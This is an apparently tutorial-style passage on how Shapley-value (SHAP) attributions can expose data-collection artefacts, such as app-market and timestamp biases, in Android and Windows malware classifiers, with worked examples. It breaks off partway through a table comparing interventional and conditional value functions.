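# Shapley-value attributions as a test for data-collection artefacts in malware classifiers

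## What can a malware classifier learn besides malware?

A malware classifier is a program that predicts from measurements of a file whether the file is malicious. Developers train such classifiers on large collections of labelled files, and published scores are often close to perfect. But if the malicious files in a collection came from one source or period and the benign files from another, a classifier can score 99% by recognising the source or period rather than malicious behaviour. To find out what a classifier has learned, researchers often compute attributions, which are numbers that divide a single prediction among the measured properties of the file. Many attributions are based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a payoff among players. An attribution directly describes the classifier, and conclusions about the dataset or about malware in general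 need further argument.

### Files and features

Static analysis inspects a file without running it and produces a list of features, each a measured property of the file, such as a requested permission or the entropy of its bytes (roughly, how random they look). These features are the only information the classifier receives about the file.

An Android app's developer must declare in its manifest the permissions it requests (to send text messages, say), the hardware it needs, the names of its components and the system events that start it. The app's code is bytecode in the dex format, from which a disassembler can recover calls to Android's programming interface (API calls) and any web addresses written into the program. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) extracts eight sets of strings from the manifest and code, about 545,000 different strings in its data, and represents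 each app as a vector with a 1 for every string the app contains and a 0 for every other string. Its classifier, a linear support vector machine, learns a weight for each string, adds up the weights of the strings present in an app and flags the app if the sum exceeds a threshold. Any web address in the code counts as a feature, whether or not the app does anything harmful with it.

Windows programs come as Portable Executable (PE) files. A PE file's headers record the type of machine it targets, a timestamp and the version of the linker, the tool that assembled the program from compiled parts. Its sections hold code, data and resources such as icons, and an import table lists the system functions the program calls. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) published eight groups of features for 1.1 million PE files. Five are parsed from the headers, sections, imports and exports, and three are computed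 from the raw bytes and printable strings. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended the scheme to 3.2 million files in six formats. It added features for digital signatures, for 88 errors and warnings that parsing a file can trigger, and for the Rich header, an undocumented record of the tools that compiled and linked the program. Many of these features describe how a file was built or packaged, and only indirectly what it does.

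### Training and scores

A developer divides the labelled files into a training set and a test set, fits the classifier to the training set, and scores it on the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the data into k parts and trains and tests k times, using each part once as the test set. The benchmark classifier for EMBER features is a gradient-boosted ensemble of decision trees, which adds up the outputs of a long series of small trees.

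With malware as the positive class, every prediction is a true positive (TP, malware flagged as malware), a false positive (FP, a benign file flagged), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN, malware missed). The standard measures follow from the counts:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all files classified correctly
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged files that are malware
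- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malware that the classifier catches
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

Most classifiers output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a file counts as malware. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

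When malware is rare, accuracy and AUC can both look excellent even if many of a detector's alarms are false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. With 100 benign files for each malicious one, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones, so its precision is about one half. The EMBER2024 benchmark shows the effect on real files. The AUC was 0.9969 on the ordinary test set. Joyce and colleagues then paired the benign test files with about 6,300 malicious files that no antivirus product had initially detected. The AUC fell to 0.9542, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.5722.

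### How artefacts get into a dataset

An artefact of data collection is a pattern that separates the classes in a dataset because of how the samples were gathered rather than what the files do. A spurious feature predicts the label in the dataset but has no meaningful connection to the property the label is meant to record. For example, a web address may be common among the benign apps in a dataset only because they were taken from one store. Sampling bias is the broader problem of collected data that do not adequately represent the files the classifier will be used on. It often produces artefacts, but a sample can also be unrepresentative in ways that affect the classes equally. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and a valid signal for another. Knowing which market an app came from might help an operator who only wants to rank incoming files by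 risk, but a researcher who wants to detect malicious activity should not rely on it.

Many artefacts come from app markets. AndroZoo, an archive widely used in Android research, held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources when Arp and colleagues examined it. About 80% of all its apps came from Google Play, but 70% of those that at least ten antivirus products had flagged came from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples benign and clearly malicious apps from the archive will get benign apps mostly from Google Play and malicious ones mostly from Chinese markets. The Drebin dataset has a similar bias.

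Windows training data can have the same flaw. The training set for the Adobe Malware Classifier, an early free tool, contained about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 benign ones, and most of the benign files were Windows binaries. Critics suspected that the tool separated Windows from non-Windows software. When Anderson and Roth ran it on the EMBER test set, it flagged 53% of the benign files as malicious. They left open whether the choice of training files or only their age caused the errors.

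A classifier can also learn to tell samples apart by their age. If the benign apps are newer than the malicious ones, any API method that Android introduced in between will separate the classes, because the older apps could not have called it. Yue Liu and colleagues also examined this flaw, called temporal inconsistency, in a 2022 explanation study. In PE files, a linker version or a Rich header can reveal the year of the file or the firm that compiled it, even if the classifier has no explicit feature for either.

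Packing is a harder case because it is some evidence of malice. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it at run time. Malware authors pack their programs to hide them, but ordinary developers pack software too. EMBER's features include section names and section entropy, which can reveal packing. The common packer UPX, for example, names sections UPX0 and UPX1. If a dataset has few packed benign files, a classifier can use packing as a stand-in for malware and will then flag harmless packed programs.

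The labels come from antivirus products, usually through VirusTotal, which runs a file through about 70 of them. Researchers choose a threshold of detections and tend to discard files that fall between clean and clearly malicious. For Drebin, an app counted as malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. For the first EMBER dataset, more than 40 vendors had to flag a malicious file and none a benign one, so Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively "easy". Joyce and colleagues require five products without known business or data-sharing ties. A strict threshold keeps only widely detected malware. The AndroZoo figures show that it can also change which markets the malware comes from, so the choice of threshold can introduce an artefact related to the samples' origin.

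### Why the test score cannot expose them

Suppose a collection has 10,000 benign apps, 99% of which contain the address of an app store, and 1,000 malicious apps, 5% of which contain it. A rule that flags every app without the address catches 950 malicious apps and raises 100 false alarms. Its accuracy is 0.986 and its recall is 0.95, although it uses no information about what the apps do.

If the apps are split at random into a training half and a test half, then, apart from chance, the address is equally common among the benign apps in each half and equally rare among the malicious apps in each. A classifier that learns the rule from the training half will therefore do about as well on the test half. Cross-validation averages over several such splits, and a larger test set estimates the same inflated figure more precisely, so neither reveals the problem. Detecting it requires test files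 in which the artefact does not predict the label, or a way to look at what the classifier uses.

In an experiment on app markets, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The first also contained 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina, and the second contained 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. At least ten scanners had flagged each malicious app. They trained linear support vector machines on each dataset, once with Drebin's features and once with Opseqs' features, which are short sequences of bytecode instructions.

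| Features and measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| Drebin, precision | 0.968 | 0.930 |
| Drebin, recall | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| Opseqs, accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Opseqs, precision | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Opseqs, recall | 0.883 | 0.734 |

Drebin's accuracy barely changed, but when scaled to all 11,000 apps, its figures imply that missed malicious apps rose from 36 to 154 and false alarms from about 32 to about 64. Accuracy barely reflects this increase because ten elevenths of the apps are benign, so a program that flagged nothing would reach 0.909.

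More direct evidence came from the learned weights, where the address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most strongly towards "benign". The slides for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* place it among the top features in the mixed-market dataset. A link to the official store indicates which store an app was written for, but not whether the app steals data. Arp and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to distinguish apps by origin.

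The weight on the address is good evidence for that conclusion, but the drop in recall is weaker evidence because the experiment changed the malware as well as the market, and malware that got into Google Play may be harder to recognise. Recall fell even further for Opseqs, which has no web addresses among its features. Other traces of the market in the code and harder malware may both have contributed to that fall, and the two datasets alone cannot separate their effects. Arp and colleagues also trained Drebin on single markets and obtained F1 scores of 0.879 for Google Play, 0.838 for Anzhi and 0.807 for AppChina, against 0.885 for apps drawn from AndroZoo regardless of origin. They read the highest figure as a clear sign of sampling bias, though it is only 0.006 above the score for Google Play alone.

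The same authors reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, six of them on malware detection and the rest on subjects such as network intrusion and vulnerability discovery. They judged spurious correlations to be present in 20% of the 30 papers (six) and sampling bias to be at least partly present in 90%. The figure for spurious correlations is best taken as a minimum, because the reviewers often could not tell when a paper made no attempt to explain its model's decisions, and they gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. They recommend explanation methods for this reason. They also ran similar case studies in three other areas of security.

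### Splitting by date

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) offered the first systematic remedy, which concerned time. It assembled 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious, and reran two well-known classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, the second of which models the order of API calls in an app. Under tenfold cross-validation, their F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of close variants, so a random split almost guarantees that the training set contains members of every family in the test set, whereas new families keep appearing once a classifier is in use.

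That decline is mostly due to changes in malware. In another test, more directly relevant to artefacts, they took the benign and malicious apps from non-overlapping periods, as can happen when the two classes come from different archives. The scores rose to 0.77 for Drebin and 0.65 for MaMaDroid. They attribute the rise to the classifier being able to distinguish old apps from new ones, for instance by API methods that did not exist when the malicious apps were written.

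Pendlebury and colleagues drew up three conditions for a realistic test. Every training file must be older than every test file. Within each slot of the test period, benign and malicious files must come from the same span of time. And the share of malware in the test set must match its share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android. They also proposed a summary score, the area under time, for a measure f (such as F1) taken in N successive test slots:

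AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k+1) + f(x_k)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the performance curve over the test period, and it equals 1 for a classifier that stays perfect throughout. Over 24 months, a deep network built on Drebin's features scored 0.64 and Drebin scored 0.58, although the two had performed about equally in cross-validation. Experiments in the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), indicate that even regular retraining may not keep a classifier's performance steady.

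Under the second condition, the test remains fair if the classes differ in date in the training set but not in the test set, yet the classifier may still have learned the dates. If it has, its score will be lower, but the score alone is not enough to identify the cause. EMBER2024 uses a time-aware split, with the first 52 weeks of files for training and the last 12 for testing. Each week has equal numbers of malicious and benign files of each format.

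### What time-aware splits leave in place

Splitting a dataset by date does not remove artefacts of the app market. If the benign apps on both sides of a 2015 split all come from Google Play, traces of the store appear in both halves, just as they would under a random split. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues came to this problem in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025, revised 2026) through a discrepancy between two respected Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both datasets satisfy the conditions of Pendlebury and colleagues, but five different classifiers all had higher F1 scores on APIGraph over the same years, 2014 to 2018.

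The APIGraph and Transcendent datasets differ in where their apps come from. Nearly all of APIGraph's benign apps are on Google Play, while 82% of its malicious apps are in VirusShare, a public malware collection, and only 10% are on Google Play. In Transcendent, 95% of the benign apps and 49% of the malicious ones are on Google Play. To measure the effect of such a mismatch, Chow and colleagues collected 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same number of each from third-party markets, then combined them in different ways. Each training set had equal numbers of benign and malicious apps, while each test set was 10% malware.

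| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin F1 | Range over five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from Google Play | All from Google Play | 0.776 | 0.524–0.841 |
| All from Google Play | All from third-party markets | 0.265 | 0.227–0.298 |
| All from third-party markets | All from Google Play | 0.415 | 0.262–0.416 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from third-party markets | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.814–0.936 |
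| Benign from Google Play, malware from third-party markets | Arrangement reversed | 0.082 | 0.061–0.082 |

The last two rows are the most telling result in this literature on markets. Drebin's score of 0.899 would count as a success in many papers, but it fell to 0.082 when the markets were swapped. Flagging every app in that test set would have scored 0.18. A classifier can do that much worse than indiscriminate flagging only if it systematically follows a signal that now indicates the wrong class. Moving to an unfamiliar market lowers scores considerably even without a swap, as the second and third rows show, but they stayed well above 0.18 when both classes came from the same market. The comparison therefore supports the market explanation better than the earlier experiment could. Its main limitation is that Chow and colleagues had too few apps to split these sets by date.

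They examined four other choices that dataset makers seldom discuss. One is which date to assign to an app. The date inside an app's code file is easy to forge, and Android development kits released after 2016 remove it by default. The date of first submission to VirusTotal is no substitute. Compared month by month, the distributions of VirusTotal submission dates and Google Play upload dates had a mean similarity of only 0.13 to 0.23, where 1 means identical. Old malware also reappears. In 2025, they drew a new sample from the period 2014 to 2018, following Transcendent's procedure, and got a different mix of malware families from the one available in 2019. They recommend using the date an app market published the app.

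The detection threshold also matters, though its effect is less uniform. A threshold of 4 excludes more than 56% of the apps in AndroZoo that at least one product has flagged. HCC was the strongest of the five classifiers in most of Chow and colleagues' tests. Lowering APIGraph's threshold from 15 to 2 reduced HCC's area under time from 0.84 to 0.77, and to 0.68 over the last 18 months. On Transcendent, the choice between 2 and 15 made no significant difference over the full period. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2, the lowest that earlier work had found to give stable labels.

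Results also depend on which years are used for training and testing. MalScan, a classifier based on the graph of calls between functions, had an area under time of 0.42 on Transcendent when trained on data from 2015 and tested on data from 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. A researcher who used only one split could report either figure. The proposed solution is to repeat the test over successive years and report the mean and standard deviation.

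The last choice is the size of the dataset. Chow and colleagues found that none of the dataset makers they surveyed had justified theirs. They calculated a statistically adequate number of malicious apps and added nine benign apps for each. Following their other recommendations as well, this gave 19,645 malicious and 176,805 benign apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2023. On such data, the five classifiers' average F1 scores over time were between 0.27 and 0.46, far below the 0.9 and above reported in much of the literature. Chow and colleagues caution that a lower score does not in itself make a dataset more representative.

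Chow and colleagues identified 42 datasets in 527 papers on Android malware detection, and 40 of them violated at least three of the group's five recommendations. More than half mixed apps from different sources. This evidence covers only Android, the one platform with large, dated archives of both benign and malicious files. Windows has no central market whose publication dates could be used to date files, and EMBER2024 dates its files by first submission to VirusTotal.

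## How does the Shapley value divide a prediction among features?

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a gain that several participants have produced together. This is difficult because what one participant adds often depends on who has already joined. Shapley's rule considers every order in which the participants could join, measures how much the total changes when each one joins, and averages those changes for each participant. Explanation methods apply this rule to a classifier by treating a file's features as the participants and the classifier's output as the total.

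### The formula

Game theorists call the participants players and any subset of them a coalition. A value function v gives the total v(C) that each coalition C would achieve by itself, and it is usually 0 for the empty coalition. When player i joins C, the total changes by v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), the player's marginal contribution to C. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], summed over every coalition C that does not contain i

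Here |C| is the number of players in C, and n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 is the number of orders in which n players can join. If exactly the members of C join before player i, they can do so in |C|! orders, and the remaining n − |C| − 1 players can follow in (n − |C| − 1)! orders. The weight of C is therefore the probability that the members of C, and no other players, join before player i if all orders are equally likely.

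### A worked example

Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that an Android app is malicious. One app requests permission to send text messages (S), calls an API method that Android has since deprecated (D), and contains padding bytes (P), which the classifier does not use. The expected output is 0.10 when none of these features is known, 0.20 when only S is known, 0.50 when only D is known, and 0.90 when both S and D are known. Knowing P as well never changes the expected output. Together, the three features must therefore account for the rise of 0.80 from 0.10 to 0.90.

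| Joining order | S adds | D adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, D, P | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| S, P, D | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| P, S, D | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| D, S, P | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| D, P, S | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| P, D, S | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 |

The permission contributes 0.10 if it is added before the deprecated call and 0.40 if it is added after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the permission's Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The deprecated call contributes 0.40 if it is added before the permission and 0.70 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The attributions sum to 0.80, and more than two thirds of that comes from a feature that may indicate little except the app's age.

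### Axioms and uniqueness

Shapley justified the rule by four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the total for all players together.
- Symmetry: two players receive equal shares if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who never changes the total receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the totals in one game are the sums of the totals in two others, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in those two games.

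Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms for every game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, which writes each game as a weighted sum of simple games. In a simple game, a coalition achieves a total of 1 if it includes every member of a required group, and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are null players and receive nothing. The group's members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they share the total equally. Additivity then determines every player's share in the original game.

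The worked example breaks into three simple games. The permission alone is worth 0.10, the deprecated call alone is worth 0.40, and the two together are worth a further 0.30. The Shapley value splits the 0.30 equally, which gives 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 for the permission and 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 for the call. More than half of the permission's attribution depends on its combination with the deprecated call, but this can't be seen from the figure of 0.25 alone. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which report the separate and joint effects for each pair of features.

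Additivity is the least obvious of the axioms as a principle of fairness, but the result does not depend on it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's share must be at least as large too. Only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency together. An analyst with a single prediction to explain also does not need to apply the axioms to every conceivable game. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to apply them to games built from the given game and its subgames, in which only some of the players take part.

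Other rules are possible if one gives up an axiom. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives equal weight to every coalition instead of every joining order. It produces the same attributions in the worked example, but the two rules differ when three features interact. Suppose a classifier's output rises by 0.60 only if three features are all known. The Shapley value assigns 0.20 to each. The Banzhaf value averages each feature's contribution over the four coalitions of the other two features. That contribution is 0.60 when both of the others are known and zero otherwise, so each feature receives 0.15. The shares sum to 0.45 instead of 0.60, which violates efficiency.

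The uniqueness theorem guarantees a single set of Shapley values only for a given value function, so two analysts who choose different value functions for the same classifier and file may get different Shapley values. The theorem also concerns only how to divide a total fairly, not whether a fair division helps anyone find an artefact.

### From a prediction to a game

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated each prediction as a game and called the resulting attributions SHAP values, short for Shapley additive explanations. Sarpong and Commey credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an earlier method that explained single classifications by sampling feature subsets. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to show that six existing explanation methods had the same additive form, and that only Shapley values gave this form a certain set of desirable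 properties.

For a classifier f and a file x, the construction has four steps:

1. Treat each feature as a player.
2. For each coalition C, define v(C) as the expected output of f when the features in C have the values they have in x and the others are unknown.
3. Take the expected output with no features known as the base value, φ_0.
4. Compute each feature's Shapley value from the differences between coalitions.

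The explanation is then a sum, f(x) = φ_0 + φ_1 + … + φ_M, where M is the number of features. Most classifiers cannot process a file with unknown features, so the value function has to fill them in, usually with values from a background sample of files.

Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley value is the only attribution method with three properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the base value to sum to the output. Missingness requires a feature whose value is unknown to receive an attribution of zero. A permission that an app is known not to request has the value 0, so it is not missing in this sense and can receive a nonzero attribution. Consistency, which is close to Young's strong monotonicity, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before.

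Lundberg, Erion and Lee illustrate consistency with two small decision trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. The first outputs 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the average output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP divides the remaining 60 points equally, 30 to each. An older method, due to Saabas, follows the order in which the tree tests the symptoms. Testing fever first raises the expected output from 20 to 40, and testing cough then raises it to 80, so fever receives 20 and cough 40. The second tree adds 10 points for cough and tests cough first. Cough now has a larger effect, but its share under Saabas's method falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. When 34 people were asked to divide the first tree's 60 points, an equal split was the most common answer. This supports averaging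 over orders as a way of sharing credit, at least in a case simple enough for people to judge.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, point out that these guarantees apply only once the analyst has chosen the players, the rule for missing features, the background data and how coalitions correspond to inputs. For a Windows program, an analyst could treat every entry in a table of byte frequencies as a separate player or the whole table as one, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice.

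### Why exact computation is so expensive

An exact calculation requires the value of every coalition. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, because every existing one can occur with or without it. Three features form 8 coalitions, 20 form about a million, and 30 form more than a billion. Each value may be an average over many background files. With 100 files and 20 features, explaining one prediction takes about 105 million runs of the classifier. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features, far fewer than Drebin uses.

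The simplest approximation samples joining orders at random and averages each feature's marginal contributions over them. The estimate is correct on average, but its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, samples coalitions instead and estimates all attributions together:

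1. Draw a sample of coalitions and represent each by a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every known feature.
2. Estimate the value of each coalition by filling in the missing features from the background data and averaging the classifier's outputs.
3. Give each coalition the weight (M − 1) / [(M choose |C|) × |C| × (M − |C|)], where (M choose |C|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the coalition values from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the attributions.

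The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition. KernelSHAP therefore requires the regression to match those two exactly, which fixes the base value and the sum of the attributions. If the sample includes every coalition, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. In the worked example, the other six coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. Because the attributions must sum to 0.80, the errors involving the permission reduce to (φ_S − 0.10)² + (φ_S − 0.40)². This expression is smallest when φ_S is 0.25, halfway between the permission's two marginal contributions. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the deprecated call and 0 for the padding.

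The weights become very unequal as the number of features grows. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. A coalition with one feature known, or all but one, isolates the effect of a single feature. A coalition of ten mixes many effects and is one of 184,756 coalitions of that size. LIME, an earlier method, also fits a weighted linear regression to altered inputs, but its users choose the weights by rule of thumb, so its coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

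KernelSHAP works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 of 100, it needed fewer runs of the model than order sampling for similar accuracy. Its estimates still vary from run to run, and it can be slow for a whole dataset. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, calculated that precise estimates from methods of this kind would take almost two days of processor time for a medical dataset of 10,745 hospital visits and 333 features.

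### TreeSHAP

Decision trees allow an exact shortcut, which matters for malware because many classifiers, including the EMBER benchmark model, are ensembles of trees. In each tree, a file passes through tests of one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. To find a coalition's value, the calculation follows the file down the tree. It takes the file's usual branch when the tested feature is in the coalition. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training files that took it. The coalition's value is the weighted average of the leaves.

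Repeating this for every coalition would take time proportional to T × L × 2^M, for M features and T trees with at most L leaves each. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee published in 2018, instead makes a single pass through each tree and records what proportion of all coalitions would reach each branch. It keeps a separate record for each coalition size, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. At each leaf, it adds the leaf's number, suitably weighted, to the attributions of the features tested on the path to that leaf. It can leave out the other features because they have no effect there.

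The time is then proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree, so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's attribution for an ensemble is the sum of its attributions for the individual trees. Explaining one prediction took 0.08 seconds for a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the factor D² to D. TreeSHAP eliminates sampling error, but the analyst still has to choose a rule for missing features. It can weight each branch by the number of training files that reached it, or draw the missing values from background data. The two rules can give different attributions when features are correlated.

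### Log-odds or probabilities

An attribution has the same units as the output it divides. According to the SHAP software library's documentation, its tree explainer by default divides log-odds for classifiers built with XGBoost or LightGBM, two packages for boosted trees, but probabilities for random forests from scikit-learn. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Users can make the explainer divide probabilities for boosted trees if they supply background data.

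The choice between probabilities and log-odds affects the relative size of attributions. Suppose each value in the worked example is a single classifier output rather than an average, so it can be converted directly. The probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 become log-odds of −2.20, −1.39, 0 and 2.20. The permission then receives 1.50 and the deprecated call 2.89, and the permission's share of the total rises from 31% to 34%.

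Near 0 or 1, a small change in probability can be a large change in log-odds. A change from 0.98 to 0.999 adds 0.019 to the probability and 3.0 to the log-odds, while a change from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.2 to the probability and 0.8 to the log-odds. Malware classifiers often give scores close to 0 or 1, so two rankings of the same features can differ simply because one uses log-odds and the other uses probabilities.

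### The linear case and Drebin's own explanations

For a linear classifier, the Shapley values follow from a short calculation. Let f(x) = b + Σ w_j x_j, where w_j is the weight of feature j, and assume that the features are independent, so that the known ones carry no information about the missing ones. Each missing feature then contributes its weight times its average value, E[x_j]:

v(C) = b + Σ (j in C) w_j x_j + Σ (j not in C) w_j E[x_j]

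If feature i joins, the term w_i E[x_i] becomes w_i x_i and nothing else changes. Its marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so the average over all orders is also the same:

φ_i = w_i (x_i − E[x_i])

For a linear model, the base value is the average output, b + Σ w_j E[x_j]. Lundberg and Lee's corollary gives it as b, but the base value and the attributions would then sum to f(x) only if Σ w_j E[x_j] were zero.

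Arp and colleagues gave Drebin a simpler way to explain its predictions. They listed the features present in an app that had the largest weights towards "malicious" and turned each into a sentence, such as one stating that the app requests a certain permission. Each feature contributes w_i x_i, which is 0 if the feature is absent. This equals the Shapley value when the app is compared with one that has none of the features, whereas SHAP usually compares it with an average over real apps.

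This difference can affect whether an analyst notices an artefact. In the invented collection of 11,000 apps described earlier, 99% of the benign apps and 5% of the malicious ones contain an app store's address. The address occurs in 9,950 apps, so its average value is 0.905. Suppose a linear classifier gives it a weight of −1, and the analyst fills in missing features with values from the whole collection, regardless of the known features. For an app without the address, the address then contributes −1 × (0 − 0.905) = +0.905, a strong push towards "malicious". In Drebin's explanation of the same app, the address contributes 0 and cannot appear in the list. An analyst who relied on that list could miss that the classifier flags apps partly because they lack the address.

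The usual list of the five features with the highest weights omits the total. *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* (Daoudi, Allix and colleagues, 2021) cites a feature with a weight of 0.966 in an app from the DroidKungFu malware family. Without the other weights, a reader cannot tell whether this is most of the score or a small part. The malicious apps in the paper's test set had between four and more than a hundred features with positive weights, so a list of five might cover all of them or very few. SHAP provides a total through local accuracy, but a chart of only the top five attributions can still leave out most of the explanation.

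### From single files to a global ranking

Explanations of single files can also vary a great deal within one kind of malware. Daoudi and colleagues found 48 different features in the top-five lists of 142 DroidKungFu samples. To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers therefore combine the attributions for many files. The usual global score for feature i is the mean of its absolute attributions over m files:

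I_i = (1/m) × Σ |φ_i(x_k)|, summed over k = 1 to m

Averaging signed attributions can hide an important feature because positive and negative values cancel. For a linear model, the signed average over the background data is always 0, since the average of x_i − E[x_i] is 0. The store address, for example, has an attribution of −0.095 in each of the 9,950 apps that contain it and +0.905 in each of the 1,050 that do not. These sum to zero apart from rounding, but the mean absolute attribution is 0.173.

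Even the average absolute attribution depends on which files the researcher includes. For the store address, it is 0.86 over the malicious apps and 0.10 over the benign ones, so the address looks less important in a mostly benign sample. Averaging each class separately avoids this problem. Within each class, the signed average also shows the direction of the effect. It is +0.85 for the malicious apps and −0.09 for the benign ones.

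Packages for boosted trees can also rank features by gain, which is the total reduction in training error from all tests on a feature, or by the number of tests on it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed that both measures can be inconsistent. In their second tree, cough had a larger effect than fever, but both measures ranked fever higher. The mean absolute SHAP value ranked cough higher.

A single average cannot distinguish a common weak effect from a rare strong one. A feature with an attribution of 5 in 1% of files and 0 in the rest has a mean absolute value of 0.05, the same as one with an attribution of 0.05 in every file. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues addressed this with summary plots, which show each file as a dot positioned by its attribution and typically coloured by the feature's value. On health records for 14,407 people, the plots showed medical measurements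 that mattered little on average but greatly raised the predicted risk of death for a few individuals. A compiler trace that affects only one malware family could be just as hard to spot in a bar chart of averages, but would appear in a summary plot as a small group of dots far from the rest.

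## What stands in for a missing feature, and how does that change the result?

A classifier cannot run on only some of a file's features. A decision tree that tests a file's entropy, for example, cannot continue without a number for it. Every SHAP value therefore depends on the rule for filling in missing features.

Analysts could avoid having to replace missing features by training a separate classifier on every subset of features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists an early method that did this. But 20 features would require about a million classifiers, and the resulting attributions would not describe the classifier in use. Later methods keep that classifier and substitute values for the missing features.

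### Two value functions

Let f be the classifier, x the file to explain, and X a random file from the relevant population. Write x_C for the file's values on the features in coalition C, and X_−C for the random file's values on all other features. The two main value functions are

interventional: v(C) = E[f(x_C, X_−C)]

conditional: v(C) = E[f(X) | X_C = x_C]

Interventional SHAP copies the known feature values into each background file, runs the classifier on these hybrids and averages the outputs. Conditional SHAP averages the outputs only over files that already share the known values. Suppose the only known feature of an app is a call to an API method that Android introduced in 2015. Interventional SHAP combines the call with permissions and web addresses from apps of any age, while conditional SHAP takes them only from apps that also make the call, nearly all of which date from 2015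 or later.

Many papers call interventional values "marginal" and conditional values "observational". *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists a third common rule, which replaces each missing feature with its value in one fixed reference file, or baseline. Averaging over many random baselines gives the interventional value.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they assumed that features were independent, which makes the conditional and interventional rules agree. Their software therefore used interventional values to approximate conditional ones.

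When features are dependent, the rules can give very different results. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a Windows program has a high-entropy section (B = 1) and 0 otherwise. The feature table also records whether the program has a section named UPX0 (R = 1), but the classifier ignores this. Half of all files have B = 1, and so do 90% of the files with R = 1. The file to explain has both features.

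| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
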